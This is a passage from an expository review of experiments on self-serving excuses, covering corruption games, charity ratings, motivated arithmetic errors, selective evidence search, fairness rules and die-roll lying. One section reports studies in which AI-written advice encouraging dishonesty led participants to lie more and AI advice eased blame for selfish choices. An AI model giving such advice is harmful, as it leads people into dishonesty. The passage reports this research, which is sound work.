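| Argentina, second version | 48% | 64% | not measured | 66% |
| Zurich | 33% | 47% | 46% | 42% |

The gap between the two groups of allocators appeared again in Zurich. But the allocators who could take a lot were close to the truth each time, and in Zurich they agreed with the neutral observers. The allocators who could take little thought too well of the sellers.

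Di Tella and colleagues had used a different benchmark, an extra treatment in which allocators had to take a fixed amount and so had no choice to justify. These allocators guessed 56% on average, about midway between the two groups in the second version. Ging-Jehli and colleagues give this result little weight because it comes from about 15 people who were still playing with a seller.

The observers also provide a test of whether knowing the allocator's limit distorts people's guesses. If it does, observers who read the two-token instructions should have expected less corruption than those who read the eight-token ones. Ging-Jehli and colleagues found no significant difference, but with fewer than 30 observers in each group, they could easily have missed a gap as large as the 14 points between the allocators.

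They explain the pattern with a model in which people enjoy giving more when they think the recipient deserves it. Suppose an allocator values a dollar for a kind seller as much as 60 cents for herself, and a dollar for an unkind one as much as 20 cents. If she has to leave him $12, believing he is kind rather than unkind is worth $4.80 to her. If she can take most of his money and leave him $2, it is worth only 80 cents. She therefore has less reason to believe he is kind when she can take more.

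This model assumes that people take pleasure in other people's income, so nobody gains by thinking a seller worse than he is. Doing so would only reduce the pleasure of seeing him paid. If an allocator instead felt guilty about taking, and guiltier when the seller was kind, she could gain by thinking him less kind than he is. Ging-Jehli and colleagues acknowledge that other models may lead to different predictions.

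The chip game fits their account better than the proverb. If the first player took nothing, second players took 5.6 chips on average. First players guessed 6.7 and neutral observers guessed 6.3, and these guesses did not differ significantly from the truth or from each other. With 80 people in each role, the plausible range for the first players' bias relative to the observers is about −0.9 to 1.8 chips, so a modest amount of cynicism could have gone unnoticed. But first players also had little need to exaggerate, because an accurate view of the second player already gave them a good reason to take his chips first.

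Even the gap between the two groups of allocators is uncertain. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with a larger sample than the original and did not find the gap. If anything, beliefs differed in the opposite direction. Comparing this result with the Zurich replication and another by the Pittsburgh class, Verrina concludes that self-serving beliefs about other players are sensitive to the setting and hard to detect. These games therefore provide mixed evidence that people think worse of someone when they can take more from him, and very little support for the stronger claim that they think worse of him than he deserves.

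### Charity ratings as a reason to keep the money

A donor who wants to think badly of a charity can often cite a published figure, such as the share of its budget that goes to overhead. In a column about her early work on excuses, Exley reports that people gave less to charter schools that sent fewer students to college, to animal shelters with lower success rates and to charities with higher overhead. Giving less for these reasons could be sensible, but the reduction was larger when people could use the figures as an excuse to keep money for themselves.

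The test follows the same logic as her comparison of safe and risky donations. Suppose a woman thinks that $10 for a shelter that saves 66% of its animals does as much good as $8 for one that saves 97%. If she would give up $5 of her own money to send $10 to the better shelter, she should give up $4 to send $10 to the weaker one. If she will give up only $2, the low rating reduces the value she places on the donation by 60% when her own money is at stake, compared with 20% when it is not.

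This calculation depends on the $5 figure, which measures the rate at which the woman trades her own money against the charity's. In the risk experiment, the list was too short to measure this exchange rate for many participants. Exley (2020), in *Using Charity Performance Metrics as an Excuse Not to Give*, mostly avoided this problem in one study by fixing the donation to the top-rated charity and raising the participant's own payment from nothing to $2 in steps of 10 cents. Someone who cares little about the charity then switches to taking the payment near the start of the list, instead of reaching the end without switching. In another study, 400 online workers chose how much money to keep or give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, and the analysis needed no exchange rate.

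The ratings in these studies were real, and the excuse lay in how much weight donors gave them. Donors need not have believed anything false about the charity. Exley therefore warns nonprofit managers that performance figures can help donors give more effectively but also help them find reasons not to give. Her column cites a 2014 study by Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy in which people gave more when they were certain that none of their donation would pay for overhead. This assurance may have removed a popular excuse, but people who sincerely dislike paying for administration would respond the same way.

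### Mistakes that favor the person making them

A poor rating is at least relevant to whether a charity deserves money. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) tested whether people also make mistakes that no sensible donor would defend, when those mistakes help them justify keeping money.

The simplest of their experiments involved addition. In an invented example, a participant chooses between taking $1.20 for herself and giving a charity 50 + 0 + 60 + 0 + 40 cents, which adds up to $1.50. If she adds carelessly, or lets the zeros make the donation look small, she can keep the $1.20 while believing that the charity loses less than it does. When both sums go to charity, she gains nothing from the same mistake.

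In the 2022 version of *Motivated Errors*, which covers 5,432 participants, Exley and Kessler report that people made addition errors when the errors could help justify a selfish choice, and that these errors disappeared when the selfish motive was removed. This makes it unlikely that the sums were just too hard. It also ties the errors to selfish motives more clearly than their research on hidden payoffs did, where many people overlooked useful information even when they had nothing to excuse.

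The other experiments used two well-known errors of judgment. Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Anchoring means shifting an estimate toward a number one has just seen, even if the number is irrelevant. Exley and Kessler found that a selfish motive could increase or reduce either error.

Errors that become less common when they are inconvenient are much better evidence of a motive than a high error rate. Suppose two newspapers criticize a charity, and both rely on the same audit. A reader who wants to keep her money may count this as two separate criticisms. If both had praised the charity because of that audit, counting it twice would make giving look more worthwhile, and she might notice that the articles share a source. Someone who was merely confused or in a hurry would have no reason to be more careful when the articles were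 favorable.

Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reran the original code on the original data and reproduced every result exactly. But the shared files lacked some of the data on individual participants, so they could not fully check whether the results depend on particular choices in the analysis. Rerunning the code also doesn't test whether new participants would behave the same way.

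### Do people believe their own excuses?

Exley and Kessler describe their results as consistent with people acting confused to justify selfishness. These people may be pretending for the experimenter, or they may be fooling themselves by checking their sums only when the first answer is unwelcome. In the second case, they would sincerely believe a total that they could easily have corrected. Paying participants to state the correct total after they had chosen could separate these possibilities. Those who had only pretended to be confused could give the right answer, while those who believed their mistake would probably repeat it.

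The corruption game comes closer to such a test, because allocators earned money for guessing correctly. If those who could take eight tokens had accused the sellers merely to look better, the prize should have reduced the difference between the groups. The Zurich experimenters also used random identity numbers in envelopes so that they could not link guesses to people, and the 14-point gap still appeared. This suggests allocators mostly believed what they reported, although some may have cared more about seeming consistent than about a modest prize.

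But if the guesses were sincere, they are poor evidence that people deceive themselves in order to take money. The allocators in Zurich who could take eight tokens guessed that 47% of sellers had accepted the side payment, and 42% had, so those who wanted to justify taking the tokens could do so with a roughly correct belief. The allocators who could take only two tokens seem to be the ones who deceived themselves, and their mistake made the sellers look better.

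## Searching for welcome evidence and asking for welcome advice

Someone who wants an excuse can look for information, interpret it correctly and still find one, as long as she decides when to stop looking or whom to ask.

### When to stop looking

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs. One will help the patient and the other will harm him, and each is equally likely to be the helpful one. The doctor earns a commission on only one of the drugs. She can run up to three tests, each of which independently favors the helpful drug two times out of three.

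A careful doctor runs all three tests and follows the majority. A second doctor stops as soon as more tests favor the commissioned drug than the other drug, and otherwise keeps testing. A third runs one test and follows the result.

| | Prescribes the commissioned drug | Prescribes the wrong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all three tests | 50% | 26% |
| Stops once the commissioned drug is ahead | 61% | 30% |
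| Runs one test | 50% | 33% |

The first two doctors make different choices only when the first test favors the commissioned drug and the next two would have favored the other drug. The second doctor never runs those two tests and prescribes the commissioned drug, which is wrong in two thirds of these cases. Yet she interprets the evidence she saw correctly, because after one favorable test the commissioned drug has a two-thirds chance of being right.

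A doctor who keeps testing after an unfavorable result harms fewer patients than one who runs a single test, because she sometimes discovers that the result was wrong. So the harm from a selfish search depends on how thoroughly the doctor would have searched without a commission.

Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, explain why someone with a conscience might search like the second doctor. In their model, people dislike believing that they are harming someone. In one version, taking the selfish option is worth

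r − α(1 − q)²

Here r is what the person gains, q is the probability that the option is harmless, and α (alpha) is how bad she would feel if she knew it was harmful. If free information arrives in small pieces and α is large enough compared with r, she searches until she is practically certain that the option is harmful, or until q reaches √(1 − r/α). In the second case, she takes the money.

If r is $9 and α is $25, she stops when she is 80% sure that the option is harmless. Her remaining doubt lowers the option's value to her from $9 to $8. Starting from 50%, she reaches 80% in five cases out of eight, for an average value of $5. If she always searched until she was certain, she could take the $9 with a clear conscience only half the time, for an average of $4.50.

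### Fishing for good news

Chen and Heese tested the model with 496 people in Bonn, mostly students. Each dictator chose between two options, one of which would take €4 from another participant. About half of the dictators earned an extra €1.25 if they chose option X, while the others earned nothing extra from either option. All of them knew that X was the harmful option for 13 out of 20 dictators.

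Before choosing, dictators could draw as many balls as they liked from a computerized box for free. The balls were 60% white if X was harmless and 60% black if it was harmful. After each draw, the screen displayed the exact probability that X was harmless, so dictators had little room to misjudge what a ball meant.

When dictators had drawn more black balls than white, those who could earn the €1.25 were 25% less likely to stop at any given point than those who could not. When dictators had drawn more white balls, those who could earn the money were 15% more likely to stop. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.03). A simpler analysis found a smaller difference that was not significant (p = 0.14), but that analysis relied on an assumption that the data did not fit.

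Chen and Heese required some dictators to draw at least one ball. When the first ball was white, 21% of those with money at stake stopped drawing, compared with 3% of those without. One white ball raised the chance that X was harmless only from 35% to about 45%, so those who stopped did so while X was still more likely than not to hurt the other person. When the first ball was black, 7% stopped with money at stake and 12% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

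Some people took X without getting good news. Of the 224 dictators who had money at stake and drew at least one ball, 37 did so after drawing more black balls than white.

The selective searching did not clearly harm the recipients. Dictators chose the harmful option 32% of the time when X paid them and 27% when it did not (p = 0.17). The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 13 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out a large increase in harm. The table of doctors suggests why the increase might be small. Dictators with nothing to gain drew a median of only five balls, so they often settled for weak evidence. The €1.25 gave people a reason to continue after bad news, and some of them then learned enough to avoid doing harm.

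Chen and Heese estimate that if the dictators with money at stake had searched like the others, they would have chosen the harmful option 38% of the time. That figure comes from a simulation that combines one group's searches with the other group's choices. It is less reliable than a direct comparison, because people who search differently may also choose differently.

### Asking only the source that can help

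A person can also search selectively by choosing her sources. Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, give the example of an employer who thinks she should pay a departing employee a bonus if he did good work. She can ask two of his clients, one a friend and the other an enemy. Neither would lie, but the friend replies only if he has something good to report, and the enemy only if he has something bad. If the employer asks only the enemy, a bad report lets her pay less, and silence seems to leave the bonus as it was.

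Silence from the enemy is mild evidence that the employee did well, so an employer who adjusted the bonus to every change in her beliefs would have to pay a little more. Asking only the enemy saves her money if she changes the bonus only once she is nearly certain about his work. The strategy also depends on her feeling bound by what she believes about the work rather than by how good it really was. If she wanted to pay him what he deserved, she would ask both clients.

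Their experiment in Cologne had 48 dictators, each of whom could get €20 to divide. All participants first took a quiz. Each dictator then committed to one amount for a recipient who had scored well and another for a recipient who had scored badly. A dictator who never learned her recipient's result would pay the average of the two.

The experimenters offered information only after that. If the recipient had scored well, the proof was in one of two gold envelopes, and if he had scored badly, it was in one of two silver ones. Dictators could open one envelope of each color. Suppose a dictator has promised €10 to a good scorer and €4 to a bad one, so she pays €7 if she doesn't know how he scored. Opening a silver envelope gives her a one-in-four chance of paying €3 less and no chance of paying more, while opening a gold one can raise what she pays but can't lower it.

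Of the 30 dictators who had promised different amounts, 13 opened only a silver envelope, about three times as many as opened only a gold one, and nine opened both. The 17 who had promised everyone the same amount had no money at stake. Most of them opened both, and hardly any opened only a silver one.

The groups are small, but the pattern is hard to explain as carelessness or a general wish to stay ignorant. It's less clear that the dictators were protecting their consciences. Their promises were binding, so a dictator who simply regretted her generosity could also have searched for the right proof, because only that would save her money. The experimenters also imposed the crude rule. Under it, a dictator who found a silver envelope empty still paid only the average, even though the chance that the recipient had scored well had risen to two thirds. Spiekermann and Weiss acknowledge that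 they did not test how many people follow such rules on their own.

### Learning about the commission first

Professional advisers often cannot avoid unwelcome evidence, but it may influence them less if they already know which recommendation will earn them more. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their choice. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. An adviser who has already judged one investment to be better may find it harder to persuade herself otherwise. Saccardo therefore suggested waiting to tell advisers about commissions, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

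Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let advisers choose the order themselves. Product A paid the client $2 with 60% probability. Product B paid $2 with either 80% or 40% probability, and both were equally likely. The adviser saw one random draw from B, either $2 or nothing, and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

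A is always worth $1.20 to the client, while B is worth about $1.33 on average after a draw of $2 and $1.00 after a draw of nothing. When the commission is on the worse product, an adviser can earn her 15 cents only by costing the client about 13 cents on average after a $2 draw, or 20 cents after a draw of nothing.

When the choice of order was free, 45% of online participants asked to see the draw before the commission, as did 55% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then charged other online participants 5 cents, a third of the commission, for one of the two orders. Thirty percent paid to see the draw first, and 41% paid to see the commission first.

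Participants who clicked at random would have chosen the costly order half the time, so these figures may overstate how many people cared about the order. But when advisers had less to gain from a biased judgment, only 13% asked to see the commission first. If the same share clicked at random in both cases, most of the 41% must have had a reason for their choice.

Advisers knew they would get the order they wanted only 75% of the time, so the researchers could separate the effect of the order from the character of the people who chose it. When the commission was on the worse product and advisers got their preferred order, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended that product 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who had asked to see the draw first. When advisers got the other order, the gap disappeared.

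An adviser who wanted the commission and felt no conflict about it would have recommended the product whether or not they saw the commission first. So at least some of those who asked to see it first seem to have needed help to act selfishly, and seeing it first helped them even though they had chosen to. Some philosophers had argued that people can't deceive themselves on purpose, because they would know what they were doing. But these advisers may not have clearly intended to deceive themselves. They only had to sense that they would feel more comfortable knowing the commission first.

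Advisers also changed their estimates of B less when the draw conflicted with their commission. This kind of bias seems to require more than a preference for good news. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) found no systematic bias in how people interpreted good and bad news about the world when their self-image and identity were not involved.

### Choosing an adviser

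An adviser who approves of everything is not much use to someone with a conscience. Suppose a woman will take a selfish option only if it is at least two thirds likely to be harmless, and she initially puts the chance at 50%. A perfectly accurate adviser would approve half the time. A more lenient one, who approves every harmless option and half of the harmful ones, would approve 75% of the time, and his approval would raise the chance that the option is harmless to two thirds, which is just enough for her. But if an adviser approves of everything, she learns nothing from his approval, so the chance stays at 50% and by her own standard she still has to refuse.

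She should therefore prefer an adviser who says no just often enough to make his approval credible. Chen and Heese derive a similar result for sources of information in general. The argument about advisers assumes, though, that she takes the adviser's leniency into account. If she forgets how lenient he is, or if the people judging her don't know, an adviser who always approves will serve her even better.

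The silver envelopes provide some evidence that people choose sources this way, since 13 of 30 dictators consulted only the source that could save them money. The clients in the delegation experiment described earlier did something similar when they hired agents who shared little, but those agents made the decision themselves. People also consider blame when they choose an adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites a study by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms. That preference doesn't show that the managers wanted a particular answer.

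### Whether advice reduces blame

Leib and colleagues tested whether the managers' preference for human advisers makes sense. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points (£4) and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Before choosing, some read advice for or against the selfish option, written either by another participant or by GPT-4, an AI model OpenAI released in 2023. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

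| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous, from AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI had written it. The difference between the two could plausibly be up to about a third of a point in either direction, so the study would probably have detected even a modestly larger reduction from human advice. Judges considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when the advice came from an AI, but did not punish them more.

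The excuse saved selfish decision-makers little money. They lost about 16 points without advice and 13 after selfish advice, and in either case they had gained 40 points by being selfish. Part of the reduction may have been a reward for following any advice, because judges punished generous decision-makers slightly less when they had followed advice than when they had ignored it. But following advice reduced punishment about three and a half times as much after a selfish choice as after a generous one.

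Each judge also rated all ten combinations of advice and behavior, which may have made the advice seem more important than it would in a single case. And the researchers had assigned the advice. Judges might be less lenient if they knew that someone had picked her adviser because she expected approval, since she would have a weaker claim that he influenced her.

Courts may be less lenient too. Leib and colleagues mention a lawyer who relied on AI tools and in October 2024 filed documents containing false information that benefited him. A judge recommended a $15,000 fine. But courts expect lawyers to check what they file, so the case is weak evidence of how people judge ordinary users of AI advice.

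AI advice can also make people less honest. Leib and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which participants lied more for money after reading AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty. Participants followed this advice about as often as advice from a person, and felt that they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one.

The advice may have led participants to lie more by persuading them that lying was acceptable, rather than by giving them an excuse. Their sense of shared responsibility fits the excuse explanation better, but they may have felt it only after they had lied. An experimenter could learn more by letting people choose between an adviser known to encourage lying and one known to discourage it. People who ask a chatbot for advice have even more freedom, because they can reword the question until they get an answer they like and then stop, as the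 second doctor did with her tests.

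## Choosing the fairness rule that pays

Someone who accepts all the facts can still choose which fairness principle to apply. A woman who nursed her mother for years may think that the child who helped most should inherit most, while her brother thinks that siblings should get equal shares. Both principles are defensible, and each benefits the person who holds it.

### Three ways to divide the same money

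Suppose Anna stuffs 60 envelopes and Ben stuffs 40, and their employer pays them both into one account. The employer tosses a coin to decide which of them earns $1.50 an envelope and which earns $0.50. Afterwards they can split the money equally, by effort (how many envelopes each stuffed) or by output (how much money each brought in).

| Rule | Ben has the higher rate ($90 in total) | Anna has the higher rate ($110 in total) |
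|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Anna $45, Ben $45 | Anna $55, Ben $55 |
| By effort | Anna $54, Ben $36 | Anna $66, Ben $44 |
| By output | Anna $30, Ben $60 | Anna $90, Ben $20 |

If Ben has the higher rate, Anna does best when they divide by effort and Ben when they divide by output. Each can defend a claim to more than half, and their claims add up to $114 when there is only $90 to divide. If the coin gives Anna the higher rate instead, she does best under the output rule and Ben does best with equal shares. Neither has to believe anything false about the other, whereas the allocators in the corruption game may have done so.

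Economists call these the egalitarian, accountability and libertarian principles. Under the accountability principle, a person's share should depend on what she can control, such as how hard she works, and not on what she can't, such as a coin toss. People who accept this principle can still disagree about what a person controls, since Anna may have stuffed more envelopes only because she has nimble fingers.

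### What people take and what they believe is fair

In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) compared people who divided money between themselves and someone else with people who had no stake. Pairs of students in Los Angeles prepared letters for mailing. In some sessions everyone earned 50 cents a letter, but some people prepared more letters than others. In other sessions everyone prepared ten letters, but one member of each pair earned more per letter. The instructions stated that the difference in pay was arbitrary.

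The people who received a fixed fee, and so had no stake, mostly divided the money by effort. When only the pay rates differed, 21 of 24 split it equally. When the number of letters differed, they divided the money roughly in proportion to the letters. After the form stopped listing each person's earnings separately, 19 of 24 divided it exactly in proportion. Dictators who had a stake in the money took more than their share of the work. One group had prepared an average of 52% of the letters and took 64% of the money. Another had prepared half the letters at the higher pay rate and took 59%.

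These dictators may have known that they were taking too much, or they may have persuaded themselves that they deserved it. In Konow's model, a dictator chooses both how much to take, y, and how much to believe it is fair to take, b. Her utility is

v(y) − D(y − b) − C(b − e)

Here v is the value of the money to her, and e is the amount she would consider fair if she had no stake. D is her discomfort at taking more than she believes is fair, and C is the effort of talking herself into that belief. D rises faster the further what she takes exceeds what she believes is fair, and C rises faster the further that belief is from e.

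In an invented example, a dictator has $10 to divide and would consider $5 fair if she had no stake. She values money at face value. She dislikes taking more than she believes is fair, and she dislikes moving that belief away from $5. Each is as bad for her as losing a quarter of the squared gap in dollars. If she can't change her belief, she takes $7, because taking another dollar would cause her more than a dollar's worth of discomfort. If she can change it, she persuades herself that $7 is fair and takes $9.

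Konow measured b by giving a second decision to 36 dictators who had earned the higher rate and had just divided their own money. This time they divided money between two strangers, one of whom also had the higher rate. Greed gave them no reason to favor that stranger, so doing so suggested they had come to believe that people with the higher rate deserved more money. On average, the unfair dictators had taken 73% for themselves, and they gave 59% to the stranger with the higher rate. One explained, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

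The choices of 31 dictators fit the model. Of these dictators, 17 had taken more than half, and 12 of the 17 also favored the stranger with the higher rate. Konow calculated how much of each unfair dictator's excess carried over to the stranger, and the average was 57%. Comparing the two group averages instead gives about 40% (9 points out of 23).

Some dictators may have sincerely believed in dividing by output from the start, but this probably explains little of the difference, because hardly any of the people with no stake did. A more serious problem is that the dictators may have wanted to look consistent, since they had just explained their first decision in writing and the experimenter knew who they were. On the other hand, almost a quarter of the unfair dictators doubted that the other person existed, so they could keep the money and later treat two strangers equally whatever they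 believed about fairness. This is one reason Konow thinks his estimate is too low.

The dictators also probably did not adopt the output rule itself. Under that rule, a dictator who earned 75 cents a letter should take 75% of the money, and one who earned 55 cents should take 55%. But dictators with higher rates did not take more for themselves, and they gave somewhat more to the stranger. Many of them seem to have used the higher rate as a reason to take extra, but not to decide how much.

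### Reading a case from one side

People can also disagree about fairness because they give different weight to the same facts. Konow describes a 1993 experiment in which Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant in an injury case based on a real trial. After reading the same material, participants predicted the judge's award and said what settlement they considered fair. They then negotiated over real money. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's actual award determined their payments.

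Plaintiffs and defendants both favored their own side when judging what was fair and predicting what the judge would decide. They also remembered more of the arguments that helped them and considered those arguments more important. The experimenters had assigned the sides at random, so the two groups should not have started out with different ideas of justice.

This bias can be expensive. Suppose a plaintiff expects an award of $60,000, the defendant expects $40,000, and failing to settle will cost each of them $5,000. The plaintiff will refuse anything below $55,000 and the defendant will refuse to pay more than $45,000, so they can't agree. If both expected $50,000, any settlement between $45,000 and $55,000 would leave both better off. In the experiment, pairs who settled had more similar views of the case than pairs who didn't. But this comparison can't show that the bias caused the failures,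 because stubborn people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise.

In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the case and gave their estimates, and others only afterwards. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates was smaller in the second group. But that group didn't yet know which side to exaggerate for, so the smaller gap doesn't show whether people who knew their side read the evidence differently or merely overstated their claims. In the 1993 experiment, people remembered the arguments that helped their side better, which suggests that they did read the evidence differently, although they may have remembered those arguments because they had just used them in the negotiation.

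### Changing rules with position

Whenever pay rates differed in Konow's experiment, the dictator had the higher one, so the output rule favored her. Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2011), in *Self-interest and fairness*, also studied dictators who had the lower rate. Participants earned the money by answering test questions, and a random draw determined whether the dictator's rate per correct answer was higher than, lower than or equal to the recipient's. None of the three principles alone could explain the dictators' choices. The principle that fit depended on whether the dictator had the higher or lower rate, and the researchers conclude that dictators chose whichever principle paid them most.

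People sincerely disagree about what is fair. *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* (Barron, Stüber and van Veldhuizen, 2022) cites a 2007 study by Cappelen and colleagues that found such differences. But if pay rates are assigned at random, believers in each principle should be equally common among well-paid and badly paid dictators. Sincere disagreement therefore can't explain why the two groups favor different principles, though it can explain why dictators with the same pay rate make different choices.

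Plain greed might explain it, though. Suppose Ben always takes two thirds of the money. When he has the higher rate, he takes $60 of the $90, which is what the output rule gives him. When Anna has it, he takes about $73 of the $110, and the closest of the three rules is equal shares, which would give him $55. A researcher who matched each choice to the nearest rule would conclude that Ben had switched principles, although he never had one. Taking exactly $55 in the second case would be better evidence that he felt bound by a rule, because he could have taken more.

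Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues (2012) found something like this in an ultimatum game in which pairs first produced the money together. Proposers who had produced less than half of it offered an equal split. Those who had produced more than half made offers between an equal split and one based on what each had produced. If everyone had sincerely wanted a compromise between the two rules, the less productive proposers would have offered more than half. But the other player could reject the offer, so proposers may have chosen an equal split partly because it seemed safe.

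*The Consistency of Fairness Rules* tested this more directly by observing the same person in several positions. Participants' choices seemed to follow many different rules when considered one at a time, but only selfishness and strict equality were common among people who applied the same rule throughout. Most of the inconsistency was self-serving, as participants picked the rule that was best for them in each situation.

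A change of principle suggests an excuse only if it regularly favors the person who makes it, because people also switch principles for other reasons. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, studied whether people would break a moral rule to achieve a better result. In six games, between 20% and 44% of choices put the rule ahead of the result, but individuals were not consistent across games. For instance, their answers to the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, did not predict their choices in the other games. People were more consistent when choosing between their own interests and someone else's.

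### When fairness and honesty conflict

People can also choose between quite different kinds of moral motives. In Barron and colleagues' experiment in Berlin, each decision-maker clicked on a box that showed a random number from 0 to 10 and then reported the number. She received that many euros out of €10, and another participant received the rest. She could report the true number, 5 to split the money equally, 10 to keep everything, or 0 to give everything away. Unless the true number was 5, she could not both tell the truth and split the money equally.

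| Number seen | Told the truth | Reported 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 14% | 47% |
| Above 5 | 75% | 9% |

Most people who followed one of the two motives therefore followed the one that earned them more. Someone who saw an 8 usually told the truth and kept €8, while someone who saw a 2 was more likely to lie in order to split the money equally. The decision screen labeled the options "tell the truth" and "equalize payments", which may have made it easier to find a respectable reason.

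This could happen without any change in what people value. In an invented example, lying bothers a woman as much as losing €2, and each euro she ends up ahead of the other person bothers her as much as losing 60 cents. The table shows what each report is worth to her.

| Report | She saw a 2 | She saw an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | €2.00 | €4.40 |
| 5 | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| 10 | €2.00 | €2.00 |

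She lies for the sake of equality after seeing a 2 and tells the truth after seeing an 8, but how much she cares about honesty and equality doesn't change. She weighs the two motives against their cost, as people do when they buy less of something because its price has risen.

Barron and colleagues tested this explanation by having the same people report a new number that determined two strangers' payments. People who had first seen a high number should have been more honest here too if they had persuaded themselves that honesty matters more than equality. But 38% of them told the truth, compared with 33% of those who had first seen a low number. The difference could plausibly be from about −13 to 22 percentage points, so some people may have changed their values. Even 22 points is well below the 61-point difference in truth-telling when their own money was at stake.

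Konow's unfair dictators, by contrast, applied part of their self-serving view to strangers as well. They may have had more to justify, since they had taken more than people with no stake considered fair, whereas most of the Berlin participants had followed a recognized moral motive. Konow's second decision was also nearly identical to the first, which would have encouraged people to repeat their earlier choice.

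Having two motives to choose from also made openly selfish choices less common. In Berlin, 27% of decision-makers reported 10 to get all the money. In an ordinary dictator game with the same amounts, 52% took everything, and in a game where people could lie for money without affecting another participant, 46% did. The researchers' model predicts this drop if people's values are stable, because either motive may be enough to stop someone from being selfish. If people could play down whichever motive was inconvenient, selfish choices should have become more common.

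The team registered a larger online replication in 2024, under the title *Mechanisms of Moral Motive Selection*. They planned to recruit 1,600 participants, run new tests of whether the first choice affects later ones, and test whether the results depend on which reports people can make. A later version of the paper, *Navigating moral trade-offs* (2024), reports that people in several experiments prefer the motive that better fits their self-interest.

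In the Berlin experiment, recipients were not noticeably worse off when decision-makers chose whichever motive cost them less. Decision-makers earned about as much on average as in the ordinary dictator game, which left about the same amount for recipients. Some people kept more by truthfully reporting a high number, but others no longer took everything, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

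## Lies that feel justified by what might have happened

In the Berlin experiment a computer drew the numbers, so the researchers knew which participants had lied. Most experiments on lying give people more privacy. In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die that nobody else can see, reports the number, and usually earns more for a higher one. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes the original version by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, in which a six paid nothing. Many later versions pay more for every extra point.

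A group's reports can show that some people lied, even though no single report can expose a liar. Each number comes up one time in six, so honest reports average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 3.5. If 60 people earn $1 a point, they should earn about $210 in total. If they earn $260, some of them have almost certainly lied. A smaller excess may just be luck, because the average for 60 honest people can easily fall between 3.1 and 3.9.

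### The best of three rolls

Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011), in *Justified ethicality*, used this task to test whether a roll that doesn't count can still serve as an excuse for lying. Some participants rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but were told to report only the first roll. Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017) write in *What Provides Justification for Cheating* that the numbers reported by people who rolled once looked like chance, while those reported by people who rolled three times looked as if everyone had picked the highest of their three rolls.

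The benchmark for that second pattern is the distribution of the best of three fair rolls. The chance that none of the three is a six is (5/6)³, or 57.9%, so the best roll is a six 42.1% of the time. The chance that all three are four or lower is (4/6)³, or 29.6%, which leaves 28.2% for a best roll of exactly five. The same method gives the other percentages.

| Number reported | Honest report of the first roll | Highest of three rolls |
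|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 42.1% |
| Average | 3.50 | 4.96 |

Shalvi and colleagues argue that a lie feels smaller when people have seen the better number they report. In an invented example, a woman rolls a 3, then a 5, then a 2, and is supposed to report the first roll for $1 per point. Reporting a number she never saw would bother her as much as losing $4, so she would have told the truth if she had rolled only once. Reporting a number from a later roll bothers her only as much as losing $1. She therefore reports the 5 and earns an extra $2, but she doesn't report a 6.

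This kind of lie is called justified dishonesty. The extra rolls don't make lying more profitable or easier to get away with, and they don't change what the experimenter can conclude from a report, since the first roll is equally likely to be any number either way. If people lie more after three rolls, the most likely reason is that they find the lie easier to justify to themselves. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people considered such lies less unethical when the liar had seen the better number.

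### Seeing a better number, or only imagining it

Bassarak and colleagues asked whether people need to roll the better number themselves to feel justified in lying. They give the example of someone who lives 19.5 km from work and is disappointed by her tax refund. A colleague rounded his own distance up to 20 km and got a larger refund. She may feel entitled to round up too, although she only saw him do it.

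In one experiment, 181 students in Göttingen each rolled a die in private and earned €1 for each point they reported for the first roll. One group then rolled twice more. The other two groups saw two further numbers that another participant had rolled, either with their own die or with someone else's. Students who had rolled all three numbers felt more strongly that the later ones were theirs, but they did not lie more. They reported an average of 4.35, compared with 4.23 and 4.43 in the other two groups. With about 60 people in each group, rolling the numbers oneself could still have raised or lowered the average by up to about half a point.

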